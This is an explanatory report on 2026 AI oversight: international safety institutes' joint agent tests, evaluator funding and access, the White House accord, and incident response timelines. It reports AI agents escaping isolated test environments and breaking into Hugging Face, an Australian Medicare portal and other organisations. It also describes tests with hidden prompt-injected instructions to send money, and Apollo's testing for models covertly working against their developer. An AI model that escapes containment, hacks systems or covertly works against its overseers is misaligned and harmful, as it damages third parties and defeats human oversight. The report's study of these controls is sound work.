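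Some members have since published their own answers to the open questions. France's INESIA considered what evaluators should do when they are short of time, computing power and staff. It recommends first asking which decision a test could change, then running tests that need few resources, and testing in more depth only where those find something. This is sensible advice for an institute with A$9 million a year, although the British institute's warning about low-budget tests also applies.

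### A joint test of AI agents

By November 2026 the network had published three joint testing exercises. The third, and the most relevant to recent incidents, tested AI agents. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cyber attacks.

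For the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes assembled 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were innocent requests that could still lead the agent to cause harm, such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or posting a batch of messages that included a password. The agents worked with simulated tools, so no real money or data could move.

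Singapore tested a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one on the tasks. Two other AI models and human annotators from the participating institutes graded the results. The large model passed about 46% of the time on average across the languages, and the small one about 23%. Overall performance was slightly better in English, but only because of the large model.

The agents didn't necessarily do harm in the cases they failed, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, if it couldn't get its tools to work. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in this kind of tool failure. Each model attempted the tasks only once per language, and some agents identified the setting as a simulation. Seah and colleagues present the exercise as a study of testing methods and don't name the models, so a government couldn't use the scores to decide which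 model to buy.

One AI grader disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other disagreed on 23% to 41%. When they disagreed, the graders were usually too lenient. In one case, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the graders treated the request as innocent. Automated grading is one of the main ways a small staff could test many more models. But if a grader misjudges a quarter of the tasks, people still have to read the transcripts, so the number of staff limits the number of tests.

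### Who gets to run the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses the published records of all three exercises to compare what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran independent tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations of their own in the third. The records contain no instance of Canada or Kenya running a model.

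Kenya's case is more striking because its institute did much of the intellectual work. It wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, and translated and graded the material in Kiswahili. Singapore then ran the tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the graders' mistakes had the least control over the graders.

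Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test doesn't give an institute the ability to repeat it. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one strand of the work. They also want governments and international bodies to fund standing institutions in Africa instead of one-off projects. Their reason is that all 12 African evaluation projects they studied relied on grants, credits or other resources that ran out. Their evidence comes from documents, which may leave out some of an institute's work. They acknowledge that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen a narrower role. Dividing the labour can be efficient because it avoids having many institutes run the same test.

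The arrangement leaves the smaller members exposed if a lead institute loses interest or access. Shared membership of the network evidently did not stop the White House from withholding new models from the British institute in September.

### Two scientific panels

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the British institute provides its secretariat. The Centre for Future Generations listed the report among the institute's tasks in 2024, so at least part of the cost is presumably already in the institute's budget and shouldn't be counted again.

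The first full edition appeared in January 2025, 14 months after the summit, and the second in February 2026. A yearly report is quick for international science, but roughly three doublings occur between editions. Two shorter updates also appeared in autumn 2025. Such updates help the report keep up with little extra work, because they can cover the few findings that have changed without asking more than 100 experts to review everything again.

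In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 expert members, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss the panel's findings. The panel assesses research, and neither body supervises developers. The panel had issued its first thematic brief by late September 2026, about 13 months after its creation. Elbalad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the brief and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work.

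The two panels overlap a good deal and will often need the same experts. The best case for having both is political, because every UN member state has a stake in the UN panel, while a report with a British secretariat may carry less weight with governments that had no part in it. Neither panel can examine a company's internal work without the company's permission, so both are likely to be furthest behind on unreleased models.

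### The Finnish-Norwegian proposal

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatures represent 20 countries, because two are Finnish and one belongs to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Press reports such as InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) give the number of countries as 22. The 20 countries include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

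The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

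The text leaves out almost everything that would determine whether such an institution could do its job. It names no budget, staff or starting date, and it doesn't propose a power to fine a company or stop a release. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify the thresholds either. Governments and AI companies had already agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Centre for Future Generations expected them to confirm these in France in February 2025. More than two years after Seoul, the signatories still couldn't say what the thresholds were.

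Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites under agreements with the states concerned. "Verification" of AI might mean something similar, but much of what makes nuclear inspection possible is missing. Nuclear inspectors can count and weigh the material they are looking for, while AI inspectors would need access to data centres or to the models themselves, and models are far easier to copy than uranium is. The IAEA also has about 2,500 staff. An institution with a few dozen people could set standards and call meetings, but it would probably have to borrow testers from the national institutes.

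The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Britain's absence is awkward because it coordinates the institute network, half of whose members signed. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. In *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, DCNews interprets this as a reference to President Trump's reluctance about the UN. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the subject, since smaller groups can be more focused.

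Trump's broader objection was that restraints on AI would hold back American innovation and help China. The organisers had tried to make the call acceptable to such critics by not asking for a pause or slowdown. An institution without the United States and China could still write standards and share incident reports among its members, but it would have little chance of verifying anything about the most capable models, because companies in those two countries build most of them.

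*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies signed up to a declaration in Paris on 9 November, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. The EU has renewed its push for a global pact since the US midterm elections, hoping that Trump's losses will make an agreement easier. Uuk, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Brussels is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and that von der Leyen sees an opening in the new Congress but expects it to take time. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November prefer a Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed. Competing designs are normal at this stage, but each round of talks about the form delays a decision on who will pay.

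### The US-China channel

The United States and China, the two countries missing from the Finnish-Norwegian list, made their own arrangement four days later. At a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

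Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the channel would let the United States and China alert each other directly to serious incidents. The United States expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The institute network can't easily arrange this exchange because China isn't a member.

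Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue by the deadline. The leaders' hour-long meeting also had to cover trade, Iran and shipping, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

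Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a marked change from September, when he had resisted new restraints. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

An alert channel costs very little, and it could help Beijing work out quickly whether the American government was responsible if an AI agent attacked Chinese computers. But each government can share only what it knows, so Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that nobody has reported to Washington.

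## Donors, paid auditors and independent evaluators

Governments get some of their best evidence about unreleased models from a few private organisations to which AI companies have given access. Donors support some of these organisations, developers pay others directly, and lawmakers have proposed making outside checks compulsory. The developer usually decides what evaluators can see, no matter who pays them, because it controls the models, the computers and the building.

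### What donors give

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board controls OpenAI, has promised far more than Britain spends on its institute. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants within a year, according to América TeVé's *Fundación de OpenAI promete otorgan subvenciones por $1.000 millones en un año*. This was on top of an October 2025 commitment to spend $25 billion, with no deadline. The Foundation's latest tax filing at the time showed $7.6 million in grants for 2024, less than 1/130 of the amount it pledged for the year. Even at $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

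Little of this money seems likely to pay for oversight. The Foundation plans to support health and life sciences, and work on how AI affects jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. None of this involves checking what a frontier developer does. An evaluator of OpenAI that took the money would also have a conflict of interest, because the Foundation's stake in the company was worth $130 billion by OpenAI's own valuation in October 2025.

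Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is closer to this work. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems. That figure is the size of a grant, not Redwood's annual budget. The money is mainly for technical research, but the distinction from governance isn't clear-cut here, since one of the three investigators came from Redwood when OpenAI needed outsiders to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

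Stan also describes a possible next wave of giving worth $40 billion a year, more than a thousand times the Redwood grant. It depends on two stock market listings, presumably those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators would be unwise to plan around this money, because the figure is a projection rather than a pledge.

Funding that depends on AI shares has the advantage of growing with the industry that evaluators are trying to keep up with, but it also ties evaluators' income to the success of the companies they examine. If a damaging report delays a model, it could reduce the wealth that funds the next report. Many of these donors give because they worry about AI, so they may accept that loss. The timing problem is harder to solve, because a serious accident could lower share prices just when investigators have the most to do.

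### METR's money

METR, the evaluator that worked inside Anthropic in 2026, tries to avoid depending on AI companies or their shareholders. It takes no money from the companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022. Its first large-scale funding came from the Audacious Project, and it also lists Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street as supporters.

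METR's rule on gifts from employees used to be looser. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. A limit of half would have left METR quite exposed, so the stricter rule is a clear improvement.

Some of METR's money comes from governments. The British institute is one of its supporters, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI, though METR describes the EU contract as a small part of its income. Adding METR's income to the public bodies' budgets would therefore count some money twice. It would also exaggerate the number of separate teams, because the public bodies draw on the same small group of experts that the companies invite in.

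Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than money. At the time, it had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Even at the top salary, paying all 35 would have cost less than $18 million a year, so the commitments would have covered about four years of pay.

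In her forum post, Barnes gave fundraising a larger role, because AI companies kept raising pay and METR had to compete. Both accounts can be true. Donors have made half-million-dollar salaries possible, but they can't quickly increase the number of people who know how to examine a frontier model, and the companies want the same people. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes academics leaving universities for similar reasons. The median professor of economics, philosophy or political science earns $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim, who wrote the piece, adds that access may tempt people even more than pay, since outsiders can't study the newest models.

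METR can offer its staff that access only when a company agrees. Its *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR carried out 19 of them in partnership with a company. The other three covered models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of Qwen). METR has kept its income separate from the companies, but it still needs their permission for most of its work.

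Companies have sometimes given evaluators extensive access. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR states that none had editorial control. Assessing four companies at once gives each a reason to cooperate, because a refusal would stand out.

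### What the August investigators could see

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much more constrained. Three people did the work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026): Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who has since joined METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, according to a passage of the report quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

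The watchdogs looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. But the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The review excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

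The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI had a good security reason to lock away a model that had just attacked another company, but this prevented the most useful experiments, such as changing the agents' instructions slightly to see whether they would still attack.

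METR had wanted a much deeper inquiry. It proposed that investigators ask which "motives" drove an AI's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August METR could study what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, but it couldn't trace their behaviour back through training.

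The short visit also weakened the analysis. The agents had produced far more text than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had other AI models read most of it. Wijk told The Indian Express that this analysis was often "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The models doing the analysis were similar to those involved in the attack. A company can therefore weaken an investigation's findings by limiting the investigators' time, even if it doesn't edit the report.

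METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. METR's 91-page report was the fullest account of the attack at the time, while OpenAI's 38-page report covered the whole two months in less depth. The public therefore had independent evidence for one week of that period and had to rely on OpenAI for most of the rest.

Some LessWrong readers objected that METR depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents and for free use of OpenAI's models. One, citing METR's own estimate, valued the tokens METR used in August at about $400,000. METR could pay that amount from its donations, which would answer part of the objection, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model or to the records of an attack. There is no sign that METR softened its findings to secure another invitation, though any evaluator in its position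 would have a reason to.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with ongoing access inside an AI developer, who could follow a model through training instead of arriving after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to let such evaluators in, and on 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

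OpenAI had already tried a small version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them and kept their computers on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose that it had done so, so readers couldn't tell how much, if anything, was missing.

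Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, are considerably better. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can challenge these redactions publicly without revealing what was removed.

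It matters how narrow those categories turn out to be, because Anthropic removed a lot of evidence from METR's assessment of its research speed-up. Even the embedded team has no access to the design (architecture) of Anthropic's models. That restriction is understandable, since the design would be worth a great deal to a rival. But some design changes could make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor, and an evaluator who can't see the design may struggle to tell whether this has happened.

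Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. It reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights afterward. Starting with limited access is a sensible way to build trust, but unless those rights are expanded, Anthropic can suppress a review it dislikes.

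OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same complaint at greater length. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the details the article cites support the complaint and come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors. OpenAI must approve in advance the models and documents Transluce uses and the researchers it speaks to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

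Apollo has the most clearly defined agreement. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, testing whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The weak point is that Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it may also keep an employee's important warning out of the report if the employee has no documents to support it. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo meets.

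Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but the dismissals could discourage other staff either way. METR has proposed private staff interviews, which would help if the company agreed not to ask who had said what.

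### The White House accord

OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
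2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

The design is sound, and including training is particularly useful because many of the 2026 incidents happened before the models had any customers. But the accord is voluntary, and The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it provides for no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. The accord also doesn't set technical standards for what an auditor must test.

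Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
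| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise. They are also quick by government standards, with auditors due about three months after the signing. Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to accept a job before knowing what it will check against. The board committee's deadline is the weakest, because companies promised only to aim to hold a meeting by then.

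A company could meet all four deadlines and reveal very little, because the milestones don't cover how much an auditor can see, how many people the auditor must assign or whether it may publish. OpenAI's arrangements with its four assessors may well satisfy the auditor requirement, as thezvi accepts, and still fall short of Altman's own pledge.

### When the developer pays

Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first named embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. That figure covers AI safety in general, so it isn't the price of the evaluation.

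The fee is probably a smaller problem than the evaluator's other business with the developer. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture could put much more than its evaluation fee at risk by upsetting Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators at Anthropic are supposed to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and taking no funding from it. METR meets those conditions, but it is hard to see how Accenture could.

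Companies in other industries normally pay the auditors who examine them. The National Law Review compares the accord's outside checks with the independent audits that banks, manufacturers and public companies use. But a listed company's auditors need a licence and work to agreed accounting standards, and in the United States a public regulator inspects them. The law also requires the company to publish audited accounts, so if it dismisses a difficult auditor, it must find another. The accord offers none of these protections to an AI auditor.

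AI companies do have some commercial reasons to accept a tough auditor. Customers and investors might discount a favourable report from an auditor not known for independence, and people trust METR partly because it has published findings that embarrassed the companies hosting it. Because this pressure works through a company's wish to reassure people, it is weakest when the company has something serious to hide, which is when an audit matters most.

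### Taking the choice away from developers

Accreditation would let an outside body decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer. It could also ban commercial ties like Accenture's with Anthropic. But an accrediting body needs a standard for good work, and evaluators still disagree on one. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student who studies evaluation. As testers move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents, each step adds sources of variation to the results, and she calls the outcome "a mess". An accrediting body could feasibly assess auditors' independence and technical skill now, but it could not yet certify that their tests predict how a model will behave in the world.

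Pooling the fees would address the payment problem more directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and somebody other than the developer would choose each auditor and pay it from the fund. If the accord's six companies each contributed $10 million a year, the fund would have six times the US center's current budget. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". A compulsory levy would be steadier than donations that rise and fall with AI share prices. However, even if an auditor had secure funding, the company could still deny it access to the relevant model.

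Only a legal right of access, like the EU AI Office's, deals with that problem. In the United States, Lori Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would add audit requirements, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. According to Hashim, Google called for audits of frontier models under government oversight in June 2026. The accord says its measures may eventually become law.

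Companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. A law could address this by requiring that the full report go to a regulator under a duty of confidentiality and a redacted version go to the public. Under such a law, a government official would have read the 61 pages from OpenAI's summer pilot and could have asked whether the redactions were justified.

The National Law Review warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. A right of access for auditors should last longer, because it doesn't have to specify which tests they run. Legislators could give auditors the same access as the company's own risk team, whatever tools that team is using at the time.

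These remedies would all increase demand for evaluators, who are already scarce. METR has six people inside Anthropic. If all six companies that signed the accord hosted a team of that size, the teams would need 36 people, about as many as METR employed when Barnes described how hard it was to hire.

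## How fast institutions responded to the incidents of 2026

Four incidents in 2026 help show how long public authorities take to learn that an AI agent has broken into someone's computers, and how long they then take to act. All four happened while a developer was testing a model.

### Four incidents and their dates

On the weekend of 11 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

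On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests that should have had no connection to the internet. The earliest break-in was in April. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

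The Google case is the least documented. In May, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), from the Ukrainian site bzh.life. Anthropic's earliest incident happened a month earlier, although the article calls the Gemini case the first known of its kind.

The bracketed numbers in the table are days since the event. For Anthropic, they are the shortest and longest possible intervals, because only the month of the first incident is public.

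| | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to a government | Public disclosure | First official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9) | By 16 July, from Hugging Face (5) | 16 July, by Hugging Face (5); 21 July, by OpenAI (10) | 23 July: White House says it is monitoring (12) |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August (55) | 10 September (84) | 24 September (98) | 15 September: agency takes portal offline (89) |
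| Anthropic's tests | April | Unknown | To the EU before disclosure; date unknown | 30 July (91–120) | Talks with the EU by the end of July; date unknown |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) is the source for the date of Anthropic's disclosure. The software developer Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised on 20 July that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack.

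Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team noticed test models reaching the open internet. OpenAI conceded in August that such signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Measured from late May, it took nearly two months to respond.

Hugging Face, the victim, first detected the attack on its systems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, and Anthropic found its own incidents. No public body or journalist was first to discover any of these three cases, and it is unclear who discovered the Gemini case. The British institute reported similar behaviour in its own tests in August, but finding it in a test is much easier than noticing a real break-in on somebody else's network.

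The four disclosed incidents are not a representative sample of all incidents. By October OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and Meta had disclosed that one of its models hacked another company. The four cases aren't independent either. OpenAI searched its old records because of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic apparently did the same. Such searches tend to find old incidents, which makes the delays look longer than they would be with constant monitoring. But the table omits incidents that nobody has found, so the typical delay could be longer or shorter than these dates suggest.

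### The Medicare case

The Medicare breach is the best case for tracing how long each step of the response took, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence of events.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, and said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government received formal notice. The notice came 84 days after the breach (83 in Australian time, because the breach happened on 19 June there).

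OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 in the morning to an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't open it for almost 36 hours. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now take about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. At that speed, attackers could exploit a weakness before an agency that checks its inbox once a day sees the report.

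Once the agency had read the email, it responded fairly well. It confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline four days later, with a weekend in between. It also notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, which contacted OpenAI the next day.

Word of the breach spread more slowly within the government. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon a staffer in a minister's office asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute, learned that it hadn't, and suggested briefing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". A larger budget for the institute wouldn't have helped here, because nobody had contacted it.

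The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI therefore accounted for 84 of the 98 days between the breach and its public disclosure, and the government for the other 14. The government spent some of those 14 days checking OpenAI's account against the agency's own logs. Officials also worried that OpenAI would go public first, and one planned to ask the company to say nothing without mutual agreement. So the disclosure date partly reflects how the government wanted to handle the news.

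The parliamentary hearing took place on 6 October, 26 days after the email and 12 days after Albanese's announcement. It happened quickly partly because a committee already existed. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes that parliament had appointed the committee on 20 August to examine AI in general, before the government knew about the breach.

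Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who apologised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He promised that OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, even with partial information.

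KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had recently told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours, a speed Kwon credited to real-time monitoring. The improvement from 84 days to two came without any new law, but OpenAI could just as easily drop the practice. Kwon said the company would support compulsory reporting.

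At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards testified that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. Outsiders would struggle to check that claim because the search is so expensive. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on computing to look for incidents in its own records. At that rate, 13 days of searching would cost more than Australia's institute receives in a year.

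### What the authorities have done so far

A government briefing on 18 September rated the Medicare breach "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. Less than eight weeks later, on 10 November, the government proposed its new AI regulator in response to the same breach. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. One was to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Another was to require companies to report incidents by a deadline, which the government hasn't yet set. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which is sensible because a developer that fears punishment has a reason not to look hard for incidents.

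The government plans to introduce its standards to parliament in 2027. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. Head Topics states that the agent broke no current law, while Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* says this is unclear. The question is likely to remain unsettled without a police investigation or a court case.

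Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. The FBI declined to comment. That week, members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, and a separate group of six proposed that auditors approved by the Commerce Department test the most advanced models before release, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident reaches White House; Lawmakers propose emergency kill switch*.

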